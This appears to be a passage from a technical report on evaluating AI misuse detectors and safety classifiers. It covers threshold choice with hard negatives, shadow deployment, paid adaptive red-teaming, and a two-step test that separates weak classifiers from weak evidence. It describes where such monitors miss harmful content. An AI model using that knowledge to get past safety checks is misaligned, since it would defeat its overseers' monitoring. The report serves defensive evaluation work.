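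The choice of hard negatives can change which detector performs better. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds using harmless requests with alarming words, some probes caught about 50 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did. At the same threshold, one of those probes flagged 59% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, compared with 4% for refusals. The probes did worse than refusals when thresholds were set on the jailbreak-style prompts instead. A developer should therefore report results for each harmless set separately, using the same threshold for all sets.

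Shadow deployment, which Anthropic used for a month before relying on its production system, measures the escalation rate, the running cost and the share of real traffic that the system would flag. If harm is rare, the false positive rate is close to that share and can't be much higher. But recall remains unknown because of verification bias. Users also don't see the new refusals, so the test can't measure how they would respond.

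In adaptive red-teaming, people are paid to attack the system and can change their approach as they learn. This measures how much effort a determined person needs to get past it, which a static set of old attacks can't do. He, Sel and colleagues acknowledge that limit in their own tests. Red-teaming doesn't measure how the system affects ordinary users, though, and it may produce too few successful attacks to rank systems. Anthropic, for example, counted between 1 and 13 for each of its four systems.

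A fair comparison between versions of the system needs separate attackers for each version, with similar skill, time and rewards. Replaying saved successful attacks against every version is unfair to the version that people attacked, because the saved set contains only attacks that version failed to stop.

### Weak detector or weak evidence

Once the developer knows which items the system gets wrong, they can use a two-step test to help find out why. They first give a much stronger classifier, or several experts, exactly the content that the original classifier received. They then add context, such as the model's response, earlier messages or the account's history. If results improve at the first step, the original classifier was weak, but if they improve only after context is added, the content alone provided weak evidence.

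In the earlier example, both stages missed 90 harmful items. If a stronger classifier catches 50 of them from the same text, better training or a better model could recover about that many. If it catches another 25 once it has the context, the system would need to collect or read more to catch those. The last 15 may have wrong labels or depend on facts that the developer can't obtain.

A few precautions matter:

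- The readers should also judge harmless items, without knowing which are which, and keep the same FPR at both steps. Otherwise they could "catch" every miss by flagging everything.
- The labels need to come from someone who knew more than the classifier did. If annotators saw only the prompt, their labels can't reflect evidence outside it, and the second step may show no improvement even when context is what the system lacks.
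- Failure at the first step is only provisional evidence of weak content, because an even stronger reader might succeed.

Several published comparisons come close to the first step. On the reworded prompts, the word-count classifier caught 24% of the harmful ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught about 40% with the same number of false alarms. Both read only the prompt, so at least some of the simpler classifier's misses came from weak detection. When a probe beats a text classifier, that also suggests the text classifier's detection was weak. Gao notes that activations are a fixed function of what the model has read, so they can't contain information that the full text lacks.

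Sun and colleagues found four false warnings about scripts in web pages that no version of their prompt could clear. The likely cause is weak evidence, because the server's reply is the same whether or not the script would run. They conclude that someone would have to open the page in a browser to find out.

The conversation benchmark by Pramod and colleagues includes both steps, although it wasn't designed as this test. From single messages, Gemma 4 caught 78% of harmful conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna caught 90%, so the single messages contained enough evidence to catch much of what Gemma missed. When Gemma also saw the earlier conversation, it caught 94%. A developer who had tried only adding context would have blamed all of Gemma's original misses on weak evidence.
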